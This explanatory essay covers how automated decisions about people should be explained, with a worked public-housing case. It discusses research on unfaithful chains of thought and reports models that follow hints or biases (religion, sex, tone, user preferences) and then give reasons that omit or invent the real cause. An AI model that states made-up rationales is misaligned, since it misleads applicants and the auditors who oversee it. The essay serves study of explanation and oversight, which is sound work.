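A rationale can help a model without being readable or true. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved problems they had previously failed once researchers let them write filler, such as rows of dots, before answering. Models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps can also perform about as well as models trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit in these experiments seems to come from the extra computation rather than the meaning of the words. The experiments used specially trained models, so they do not show that the meaning is irrelevant in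 ordinary chains of thought. Barez and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that on hard problems a model needs the steps it writes, and so the chain affects the answer. Even then, a chain that ends in the right decision can leave out a second ground for refusal.

### An invented comparison over 1,000 applications

Suppose a housing agency is choosing between two systems to decide 1,000 applications. The first, a language model, reads each file, decides, and then writes a paragraph of reasons. It decides 940 cases correctly. The second, a rule system, computes its reasons from the rules that applied. It decides 910 correctly, because its rules leave out some exceptions. If half of each system's errors are wrongful refusals, the language model wrongly refuses 30 families and the rule system 45.

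One of these families owns a suitable home but is offering it for sale, so the property bar does not apply. The rule system's notice states that the family owns a suitable home and cites the rule. The decision is wrong, but the notice correctly reports what caused it, so the family knows to send in the sale listing. The agency can also correct the rule and search its records for everyone else it refused on the same ground.

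The language model's notice might also name the home, and the family could then correct the mistake just as easily. But it might instead name the family's savings, perhaps because savings are a common reason for denial. The family could then spend weeks proving that its savings are under the limit, only to be refused again because of the home. Nobody can tell from the paragraph alone whether it names the right cause. The 94% figure measures the accuracy of the decisions and does not measure how many of the paragraphs are true.

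An agency can sometimes have both accurate decisions and true reasons for them by having a language model extract the facts and a rule system make the decision, as in the housing case.

### Correct answers with incomplete reasons

*RGDT-Bench* tests models' reasons separately from their answers. Its questions concern whether a policy applies to someone, what follows from a contract, how an administrative rule applies and whether a basketball transaction complies with the rules. Zhao and colleagues ran each of 904 prompts 16 times on each of six open-weight models, which produced 86,784 responses. A language model extracted the claims in each response, and a conventional program compared them with a reference justification. A response counted as complete only if it used the right rules, judged every required condition correctly, supported those judgments with evidence, combined them properly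 and reached the right answer.

In one example, two responses correctly reject a claim. The first rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, even though she had a valid waiver. The second takes the waiver into account and rejects the claim for lack of coverage. A claimant given the first explanation would reasonably produce her waiver and expect payment.

On average, 40.2% of the correct answers had incomplete justifications. The share was highest, at 76.7%, for the weakest model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1. More accurate models tended to justify their answers better, and in each of the three model families, the larger model gave complete justifications more often. But even the strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, which answered 87.7% of the questions correctly and had the lowest share, gave incomplete justifications for 24.8% of its correct answers.

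The standard counts a response as incomplete if it skips any required condition, even when one finding settles the answer and every statement in the response is true. This suits a notice to an applicant who, like the family in the housing case, needs to know every ground for the refusal, though it would be harsh in a logic exam. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the check on whether a response covered and combined all the conditions, the average fell only to 35.7%.

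Instructions to state every condition, rule, piece of evidence and step made little difference to the share of incomplete justifications. It fell by 2.0 percentage points in free prose and 1.3 points in structured fields, and neither change was statistically significant.

A second model may miss many of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 existing evaluators, 15 of them language models acting as judges, on correct answers only. They measured how often an evaluator scored a randomly chosen complete justification above a randomly chosen incomplete one, so guessing would score 50%. The best evaluator scored 57.3%. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 70.5% when the test set included wrong answers and 56.0% when it did not, which suggests that much of its apparent skill lay in noticing wrong answers. An evaluator trained on the benchmark's own labels scored 69.2%, but it caught only about a third of the incomplete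 justifications in a pass-or-fail test.

The automatic labels are fairly reliable, matching the combined judgments of three experts on 87% of the responses in a sample. None of the six models that wrote the responses is among the strongest now available, so the best current models may omit less. The benchmark checks only what a response states, so a model could write a complete justification even if it reached its decision in some other way.

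### How often researchers rely on the chain

Barez and colleagues examined how often AI researchers treat a chain of thought as an account of the model's reasoning. They collected the 1,000 most recent preprints that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and were at least eight pages long. These dated from April 2024 to June 2025. From this set, they took the preprints that used words related to interpretability or transparency, and used GPT-4o to sort them into levels based on excerpts. A preprint's level depended on which of its claims would become false if chains of thought turned out not to reflect the model's computation.

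By this test, 21.7% of the papers relied on the chain. In 18.6% it was part of a method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its reasoning, and in 3.1% it was used for safety or deployment. Another 15.2% presented chains to people as explanations but did not use them for anything else. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers to support a conclusion about those fields.

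The 21.7% figure is probably too high. In one check, a human reader classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o had marked ten papers as relying on the chain when the reader had not, and nine of those ten made no explicit claim about interpretability. Ten false positives in 100 papers is a lot when the total is about 22 in 100. The survey also covers only research papers, and companies that deploy models may rely on chains more or less often than researchers do.

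### Scoring explanation methods against the AI Act

Lawyers and computer scientists have also asked whether methods designed to explain models meet legal requirements. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten such methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. All ten work on many kinds of trained model, and none is a rationale written by a language model.

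They first translated each provision into properties. On their reading, an explanation of an individual decision under Article 86 must include all the factors that influenced the output and no others. It must also be short, stable (similar cases get similar explanations) and somewhat hard to manipulate. They rated every method from 1 to 5 on each property, divided the ratings by five and averaged them within three categories: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. The overall score is the mean of the three category averages.

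For Article 86, SHAP, an attribution method, scored highest with 0.80. Anchors came second with 0.68. It looks for a short if-then rule that is enough to produce the model's output, such as "if savings are above this amount, deny". It scored 0.70 for faithfulness, 0.33 for robustness and 1.00 for complexity. Its robustness score is low because it received the lowest possible rating for stability. Its search is random, so it can find different rules on different runs. The short rules earn a high complexity score, which offsets the low robustness score in the average, but an applicant who asked twice and received two different reasons would probably not think brevity made up for the inconsistency.

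Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, and the rankings stayed the same. The ratings themselves are less certain, because ChatGPT proposed the first version and the researchers then revised every score based on the literature. They warn that the ratings only compare the ten methods with one another and that a high score does not prove compliance. SHAP's 5 out of 5 for avoiding irrelevant factors therefore means that it did best among these methods, and a lender could not cite the score as evidence that its explanations are correct.

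*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection, the duties of company managers and product liability. It concludes that each area requires different properties and that current methods do not fully meet the requirements. The methods fall short mainly in the correctness of their explanations and in estimating how confident one can be in them. A method can therefore outperform its competitors and still not meet the legal requirements.

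### Whether decisions need a justification instead

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give consumers. Developers created them to understand and improve their models. Someone who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a refusal of credit does not know whether the lender was entitled to consider her age or what she can do about the refusal. In earlier research that Górski describes, even lawyers were unsure how to interpret such explanations, which included texts with the most influential passages highlighted. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction" because the lender formally complies with the law while the consumer gains nothing she can use.

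The alternative rests on a distinction from the philosophy of science. The context of discovery is how someone arrived at a conclusion, and the context of justification is the set of reasons that support it. A judge has to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but nobody expects her to report her mood or the activity of her neurons. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply state that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should meet the same standard by giving the consumer the facts of her case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and a chain of argument that she can challenge. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that methods based on arguments are the most robust choice for legal systems.

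Górski is right that a consumer has little use for a table of weights, but the comparison with judges is less convincing. An appeal court can overturn a judgment if the judge's stated reasons do not hold, whatever her real reasons were. Disproving the stated reason for a model's score does not change the score, because the model will produce the same number when the lender runs it again. A lender could promise to reverse any refusal whose stated reason proves false. Without such a commitment, a justification may be as fictional as the table of weights.

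A justification can also hide discrimination. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) warns that an unfaithful explanation in a legal setting can look principled while hiding bias. In the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, a bank could have written a respectable justification, based on debts and income, for many of the denials caused by the neighbourhood figures.

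Technical methods can help expose such cases. Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that people care about explanations because they want evidence of fair treatment. A good method should show an applicant which changes within her control would have led to a favourable outcome. It should also show that irrelevant changes, such as belonging to a different group, would not have done so. The mortgage applicants lacked this second kind of evidence, which a lender can obtain only by testing the model.

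Górski would keep a role for technical methods, and suggests that a language model could turn their output into a justification, with formal rules to guard against invented facts. So the two positions are compatible. A lender can use technical methods to find out what caused a decision, then explain in ordinary language why that cause was a legitimate ground for refusal. If it was not legitimate, the lender needs to correct the decision.

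### Whether applicants should prefer accuracy

There is a serious case for choosing the more accurate system anyway. Most families apply because they want housing, which a clear refusal letter does not give them. Before its application is decided, a family has a lower risk of wrongful refusal with the invented language model, which makes 30 such errors, than with the rule system, which makes 45. Explanations also help only people who act on them, and some of those with the most to lose have little time to contest a refusal.

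The strength of this case depends on how many errors people manage to correct. If none of the language model's wrongful refusals were reversed, a third of the rule system's (15 of 45) would have to be reversed to leave the same number standing. If one in ten of the language model's were reversed, 27 would remain, and the rule system would need 40% of its wrongful refusals reversed to match. Both rates are high, so in an agency where few people appeal, the more accurate system would leave fewer families wrongly refused.

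The calculation leaves out errors that the agency corrects itself. When one true explanation reveals a missing exception, the agency can reopen every case in which it applied the same rule, including those of families who never complained. The calculation also assumes that the 94% figure is correct. An agency usually estimates accuracy on past cases, and if the applicants or the rules change, false reasons make it harder to notice that the figure no longer holds.

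Górski mentions a survey of AI in legal practice in which effectiveness mattered more than explanation. The survey reflects the views of professionals who choose tools, and people whom a system has refused may well feel differently. Neither the GDPR nor Regulation B exempts accurate systems from the duty to explain, so an organisation covered by either law cannot avoid that duty by pointing to its error rate.

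## What the explanation should contain

What an explanation contains should depend on what its readers need to do with it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes three aims for the person affected: to understand the decision, to have grounds for contesting it, and to know what to change to get a better result. The explanation must also let auditors check the decision later.

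Each aim requires different facts. The family in the housing case could understand the refusal from two sentences about its savings and its home. To contest the refusal, the family also needs the source of each figure, and to seek recourse, it needs to know both grounds for the refusal. An auditor needs to know which version of the asset limit the system applied that day.

### Counterfactual explanations

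Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals because a person can use them without understanding the model. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her one at £45,000. If she actually earns £46,000, she can dispute the figure. If £30,000 is right, she knows how large a pay rise she would have needed. Without the counterfactual, she might have to check everything the lender holds about her for errors.

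To find a counterfactual, software searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this formula, x is the person's actual data, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data x′, y′ is the desired output, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the desired output and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people, then add up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs and are therefore easier to read.

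They tried the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each of five students, the software looked for the smallest change that would lead to an average prediction. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but for the two Black students it also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

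A counterfactual can also be out of date by the time someone acts on it, since the lender may have retrained the model. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could commit by contract to approve the applicant if she meets the stated condition within a set period. Without such a commitment, few applicants could safely plan around a counterfactual.

### Recourse when several rules apply

When several rules each bar a request, an explanation can be true and still give bad advice. Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision while the request stays the same. If the reasons for a denial have no facts in common, a recourse-valid explanation must cite at least one fact from each.

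Arunkumar V gave the language model Gemma-4-12B the housing rules and the family's application. The model wrote that the family's assets exceeded the limit and cited the correct clause, but it left out the home, so the explanation did not show the family how to reverse the denial. Under the coded rules, 2,292 combinations of facts lead to denial, and 2,204 of them involve at least two reasons. In nearly all of those 2,204 combinations, addressing only one reason would not reverse the denial. In 86% of the 2,204, facts that the applicant cannot reasonably change are enough for a denial. The agency should then tell her that nothing she can do would change the result.

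The test covered 20 language models on seven sets of rules. On denials with several reasons, the five commercial models gave recourse in 92% to 99% of cases, and the 11 smallest open models in 23% to 70%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had started below 90%. In a further test on three small models, asking what the person should change made almost no difference. Those three did best, at 95% on average, when Arunkumar V gave them the complete list of reasons computed from the rules. An agency that runs a rule system should therefore store that list for every denial and have the language model write from it, instead of asking the model to work out the reasons itself.

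### Errors near a person's case

Contestation, unlike recourse, requires evidence that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation methods do not supply enough. They rank what a refused applicant might be able to show, from weakest to strongest:

- Somewhere inaccuracy: the model's estimate is wrong for some set of data close to hers.
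- Somewhere contestability: the model's decision is wrong for some set of data close to hers.
- Epistemic contestability: the decision about her is wrong, given her true data and the level of risk that the lender has chosen to accept.
- Normative contestability: the decision misjudges the fact that the lender cares about, for example because she would have repaid the loan.

Only the last two levels give a lender that takes its own standards seriously a reason to reverse a decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors reach only the first two levels, even when the applicant combines them with common-sense knowledge of lending.

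In one example built on German credit data, a model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for a request of 1,382. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the system's outputs around one case, also showed that asking for more improved the applicant's chances. Most people would expect a lender to treat two nearly identical requests alike and to count a larger request slightly against the applicant. The model has therefore probably made a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344.

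In a simplified version of their counterexample, a lender aims to approve anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying, but its model doubles the true chance for risky applicants. An applicant with a true chance of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. Her counterfactual is an applicant with a true chance of 26%, who gets an estimate of 52% and a loan. The counterfactual reveals a real error, but the lender should have refused both applicants.

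Anchors has the same limitation. It might reveal a refusal rule that covers some people the lender ought to accept, without showing that the applicant is one of them.

The German model was a decision tree that the researchers deliberately let grow too complex. It was right on 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70%. A lender with a better model would probably see fewer such oddities, but the logical point holds for any model.

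### Evidence that can overturn a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues then describe evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The first kind is predictive multiplicity, where equally good models give different results for the same person. Developers make some arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, so the same process could have produced many models of similar accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 such models would refuse an applicant and 30 would approve her. A model picked at random then has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her, since the chance is 30% if refusal is correct and 70% if approval is correct.

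That figure describes the process of picking a model and does not show that this refusal is one of the errors. The lender could reply that most of the models give the same result. Predictive multiplicity therefore seems a better reason for a human review than for an automatic reversal.

A person has a stronger case against a decision if the input values were wrong. If a loan applicant proves that the lender had her income wrong, and the model approves her with the correct figure, the lender can defend the refusal only by questioning its own model. To make this case, she needs to see the data the lender used. Freiesleben and colleagues would also let her run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

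The last kind, which they call overruling evidence, consists of facts that the model never considered and that would have changed the decision. If software flags a student for cheating, she might produce her drafts and handwritten notes. Her teacher should then drop the accusation, even if the flag was right given only the exam answers. Lenders rarely have a model that can weigh such facts, so the applicant has to argue that they matter and a person has to decide.

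The family in the housing case would need evidence against both bars, such as a corrected bank balance and a sale listing.

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that these measures cost money and might expose a company's secrets. But they argue that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate decisions if it cannot support challenges to them.

### How far counterfactuals support a challenge

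*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) finds more use for counterfactuals, partly because it asks only for evidence strong enough to trigger a review, which is a lower standard than evidence strong enough to overturn a decision.

Counterfactual explanations are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an employer's software would have offered an applicant an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has clear grounds to challenge the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave such ethical grounds aside, so the two papers conflict less than they appear to.

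Choosing the right counterfactual is difficult. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, a rejected applicant whom an employer would have hired if he had one more year of experience or if he were white. The first counterfactual is useful for recourse and the second for contestation. An employer that chooses which one to disclose has an obvious motive to choose the first. Checking thoroughly for discrimination also takes a lot of computation, because a model might favour only applicants who are both white and male. For an applicant who is neither, changing only race or only sex would reveal nothing, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of protected characteristics.

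A counterfactual can also show that a generally sound pattern does not fit one person. In another example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, but would not if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the pattern probably does not apply to him. He can make this argument only if he knows a lot about nutrition and his illness.

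Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in the data. Suppose a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio on file. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it included that ratio. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could instead show her the figure and ask whether it is correct.

They propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the law. The limit is necessary because someone with unlimited queries might reconstruct the model or infer private data. They leave open how much an organisation should have to spend on this. Showing people the inputs is much cheaper and would deal with cases like Aisha's.

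### The UK regulator's six types of explanation

The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* sorts explanations into six types by the kind of information they contain, and splits each type into process-based and outcome-based content.

| Type | About the system | About the single decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation made the system explainable | The reasons for the outcome, in plain language |
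| Responsibility | Who develops, runs and answers for the system | Strictly nothing, though it includes how to get a human review |
| Data | The training and test data and their quality | The data used in this case and their sources |
| Fairness | Steps taken to prevent bias | Whether similar people got the same outcome |
| Safety and performance | Tests of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | Whether the system ran reliably this time |
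| Impact | Expected effects on individuals and society | What the outcome means for the person, and what might have changed it |

Of the ICO's six types of explanation, rationale and data explanations contribute most to a runtime explanation. The ICO considers impact explanations often better given before a decision, and it accepts that an organisation may not be able to guarantee accuracy for an individual. It does not expect every recipient to get all six. None of the six specifically covers policy versions or guesses that fill gaps in the data, and an auditor would want to see both.

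### The fields of a decision record

The following nine fields cover what each reader needs. Later sections explain how to compute the inputs, rules and confidence.

| Field | Contents | Mainly for | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time | The result and when the system issued it | All readers | Nobody can tell which decision the explanation concerns or when the time to appeal runs out |
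| Versions | The model, rules and thresholds in force | Auditor, engineer | A rerun may use a newer limit and give a different result |
| Inputs and sources | Each value used, with the document and page | Person, reviewer | A misread figure stays hidden |
| Rules applied | Every rule checked, with its result | Person, reviewer, auditor | The person fixes one problem and gets a second refusal |
| Assumptions | Each value that no document supplied, and the basis for it | Person, reviewer | A guess looks like a fact, so nobody sends the missing document |
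| Confidence | How likely each uncertain finding is to be right | Reviewer, auditor | The reviewer spends as long on solid findings as on doubtful ones |
| What would change the outcome | The changes that together would reverse it | Person | She cannot judge whether to reapply |
| Human part | Who looked at the case, what they saw and what they could change | Person, regulator | An organisation can pass off a rubber stamp as a human decision |
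| Route to review | Whom to contact, by when and with what evidence | Person | She has good grounds but misses the deadline |

The rules field needs more than "pass" and "fail". *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) describes an agent that checks an application against one rule at a time and justifies each result. It can find that the application complies, does not comply, meets the condition for a policy exception, lacks necessary information, or needs manual review. An applicant who forgot to send a payslip can then learn that it is missing, instead of concluding that she earns too little. The agent also marks an application as compliant when a rule does not apply to it. A separate result for this would help auditors, because a wrongly skipped rule would otherwise look like one the system had checked.

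*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) offers a good model for the assumptions field. It presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. VERDICT labels each condition as observed, imputed or unresolved. It gives evidence from the patient's record for observed values and the policy that supplied the default for imputed ones. For unresolved values, it lists what would have to be true for the patient to be eligible.

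VERDICT also computes the smallest set of changes that would reverse its decision, for acceptances as well as refusals. For example, a patient accepted because her kidney function is within range can learn that a worse test result would exclude her. Records of approvals should include these changes, since people may need to know what could make them lose the approval. The computation is exact only for VERDICT's formal version of the case, so the stated changes may be wrong if the language model mistranslated the patient's notes.

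### The completed housing record

The record below fills in the nine fields for the family's application. The dates, page references, version numbers and confidence figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome and time | Application denied, March 2, 2027, 10:14 |
| Versions | Document reader 4.1; eligibility rules 2027-01; asset limit $100,000 |
| Inputs and sources | Net assets $112,000 (bank statement of February 12, page 2, closing balance); owns a home (property deed, page 1); income within the limit (income declaration, page 1); no disqualifying history (screening report) |
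| Rules applied | Asset limit, 24 CFR 5.618(a)(1)(i): not met. Property rule, 24 CFR 5.618(a)(1)(ii): not met, no exception found. Income rule: met. History rule: met |
| Assumptions | The statement covers all the family's net assets (agency default). The home is suitable (presumption in the regulation). The family is not offering it for sale (no listing in the file) |
| Confidence | Balance read correctly: 97%. Ownership read correctly: 99%. Both figures come from checks on similar documents and do not cover the assumptions |
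| What would change the outcome | Both of these: net assets of $100,000 or less; and proof that the home is unsuitable or for sale, or that the family does not own it |
| Human part | None before the decision |
| Route to review | Informal hearing on request to the hearings office by March 30, 2027, with any documents about the assets or the home |

### The versions for the family and the reviewer

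The agency could write this letter to the family from the record:

> We denied your application for public housing on March 2, 2027. A computer system read your documents and applied the rules, and no member of staff checked the result. There are two reasons for the denial, and either one alone prevents us from approving your application. Your bank statement of February 12 shows $112,000, and the limit is $100,000. Your deed also shows that you own a home. We assumed that it is suitable for your family and that you are not offering it for sale, because we have no documents about either point. If we have made a mistake, you can send us proof, such as a corrected statement, evidence that the home is too small or unsafe, or a sale listing. You have until March 30 to ask the hearings office for an informal hearing.

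If the family asks for a hearing, the reviewer could receive this note:

> The application was denied on two independent grounds, assets and property. It passed on income and history, and no human has reviewed it before. You should check the closing balance on page 2 of the bank statement (read as $112,000, confidence 97%) and whether the statement covers all the family's assets. The suitability of the home is a presumption. The file contains nothing about its size, its condition or a sale, so you should ask the family about all three. To approve the application, you must find that neither ground applies.

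The letter leaves out the 97%, which the family could easily mistake for the chance that the whole decision is right. It also leaves out any advice to sell the home, because the proceeds could keep the family's assets above the limit. A simple counterfactual that treats savings and property as independent would not account for this.

### What to withhold

The record may contain other people's data. A bank statement can show a relative's transfers, and a screening report can name a neighbour who complained. The agency can usually remove the names and keep the facts about the applicant. Removing too much can hurt the applicant, who may need the details to show that a report concerns somebody else with the same name. The reviewer should therefore see the full document even if the applicant does not.

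A lender can protect most trade secrets and still explain its decisions. As Wachter and colleagues note, a counterfactual shows how a few facts affected one decision without revealing the formula or anybody else's data. Letting people query the model reveals more, which is why Huang and Grote would limit the number of queries. But the less a lender discloses, the harder it is for an applicant to discover that the lender relied on something improper. An independent body that can see the withheld material reduces this problem.

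Whether to withhold details that people might exploit depends on the decision. Arunkumar V observes that listing every reason for refusing access to a computer system can help an attacker probe its rules. For public benefits, full disclosure matters more than this risk, because an applicant who gets an incomplete explanation can lose time and benefits. The agency should give every reason, or at least say there is more than one.

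Deciding what to explain is harder in fraud detection, because revealing which signals led a bank to block a payment helps thieves avoid them, but an innocent customer who gets no reasons cannot correct a mistake. The bank could let her prove her identity and confirm the payment without disclosing the signals. It should still keep the signals in the decision record, with a note of what it withheld and why, so that a reviewer can check whether the block was justified.

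## Whether a model's chain of thought can serve as the explanation

Unlike the rule system in the housing case, a language model that decides an application leaves no record of the rules it applied. The closest thing to one is its chain of thought, so an organisation might reasonably want to store it and send the applicant a shortened version. Since 2023, researchers have tested how often chains of thought omit or misstate what caused the answer.

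### Four conditions for a faithful chain

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that a chain must meet to count as a faithful explanation:

- Causal relevance: every step matters. If a tester can replace a step with its opposite and the model still gives the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- Causal dependence: the answer results from the steps, and not from some other factor that the steps merely justify.
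- Completeness: the chain discloses every factor that was critical to the answer.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows the standards that apply to it, such as logic or the law.

Causal relevance is hard to check when either of two grounds would justify a refusal on its own. Suppose a model's chain of thought states that the family's assets exceed the limit, and the home is also a ground for refusal. If a tester reverses the step about assets, the model might still deny the application because of the home, which would make the assets look irrelevant. To avoid this mistake, the tester has to remove the home from the file first.

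Barez and colleagues are not entirely consistent about soundness. They note that a chain can be faithful without being sound, because the model itself can reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. For a runtime explanation, it is better to treat soundness separately. If the model misapplied the property rule and its chain accurately showed the error, the family would have what it needs for its hearing.

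### Tests from 2023 to 2025

The best-known early experiments used models that are now obsolete, but current tests still use the same designs. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues biased the prompts for GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for example by arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position. The models often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their chains of thought never mentioned the position and instead contained detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

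Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the chain of thought instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or replaced it with filler, then checked whether an Anthropic model still gave the same answer. If it did, the altered steps had probably not mattered. The results depended heavily on the task. On three of eight sets of questions, writing a chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on a set of algebra problems it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

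Deleting or altering parts of a model's chain of thought to see whether the answer changes can mislead in either direction. A model can find the square root of 144 by recalling it, calculating it or recognising a similar problem, and if a researcher blocks one route, the model can use another. It may therefore have used a step even though deleting that step doesn't change the answer. A damaged chain may also change the answer only because it is unlike anything the model would write itself.

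In 2025, Chen and colleagues asked models the same questions with and without a hint, such as a note giving the answer as C. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. In a separate test that year, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same training in reasoning. The different results for DeepSeek-R1 show that a model's acknowledgement rate depends on the test.

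A model can also make up steps in its chain of thought. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that included the value 0.8, but an analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced 0.8 because that number led to 4.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues looked in 2025 for similar failures on ordinary questions. They asked models whether one thing was bigger than another and, separately, whether the second was bigger than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They are therefore rare in stronger models, but a model can be consistent and still omit the real cause of its answer from its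 explanation.

The same researchers found silent corrections. A model might calculate the longest side of a triangle as 16 cm, then use the correct figure, 13 cm, in the next step without comment. Barez and colleagues consider such a chain partly useful because the answer is right and a reader can spot the inconsistency. In a benefits case it could still do harm, since a letter based on the earlier step would quote the wrong figure.

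### Tests on hiring, lending and admissions

The evidence closest to automated decisions about people comes from Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They had seven models, mostly from 2025, screen job candidates and decide on loan applications and student admissions. For each task, a language model read 30 sample cases and proposed factors that might affect the decision. The software then wrote two versions of each case, one emphasising the factor and one removing or reversing it, and compared the decisions. It reported a factor if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

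In one loan test, applications differed only in a single sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion. Religion therefore decided at least one application in about 27, but the model cited it in only 12.4% of the responses where changing the religion changed the decision. In one pair, the model called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem when it refused the loan, but said creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio when it approved the loan. The refused applicant would have received a reason that was true of her finances but did not explain why the other applicant was approved.

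The other effects were of similar size, between 1.5 and 6 points, and much smaller than the neighbourhood effect in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring but usually did not cite sex as a reason. Two versions of Gemma 3 favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. A lender might never think to test for tone, and reading the chains of thought would not have prompted it to.

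The test is lenient in counting a factor as cited even when the chain mentions it only to dismiss it. A model could therefore write that religion was irrelevant, change its decision because of religion, and pass. This matters for Grok 4.1 Fast, which mentioned demographic factors far more often than the other models. It discussed one race-related factor in 67.5% of its initial responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan cases it sometimes noted such factors and called them irrelevant to the financial assessment. These remarks give an auditor something to check, but they do not show whether the factor affected the decision.

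Training a model to reason at length did not make its explanations more complete. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a conventional model of the same size and family on the loan task. Both models had the same number of significant factors that they rarely cited, though the factors differed.

The software misses some factors and may misidentify others. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and keep it out of its chain of thought, the software detected the bias in 85% of cases. It can test only the factors that a language model proposes, and its edits may change more than the intended factor, since a first name, for instance, can suggest an occupation as well as a sex. For about a third of the reported effects, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The individual figures are therefore less reliable than the overall finding that all seven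 models made decisions that depended on something their chains usually did not cite.

### Acknowledgement rates on models from 2026

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for their views on contested questions, such as a county vote on resettling refugees, and gave them evidence of what the user preferred. The evidence came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a file fetch. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, that the model had to infer them from.

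For a chain to pass, it had to state that the model was tailoring its answer to the preference. Merely mentioning the preference was not enough. The researchers then calculated how often a model followed the preference without stating this:

silent following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose chain states it)

If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those have a chain of thought that includes it, then 30% of all answers follow the preference with no mention of it in the chain of thought.

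All 15 models mentioned the tailoring less often when the evidence came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also mentioned it less often when they had to infer the preference. Misreading the evidence does not seem to be the cause, since each of the 11 models asked to identify the preference from the material alone was right more than 80% of the time.

When the models were instructed to attribute each piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, including all three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because the chains of thought got worse when the evidence was in the user's message.

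A model that decides benefit applications usually receives its evidence as raw documents, often through a tool, and these models did worst under that condition. However, applying a rule to a bank balance is different from matching a user's opinion, so the rates could be quite different for eligibility decisions. The finding is still a good reason to test a system with documents delivered as they will be in real use.

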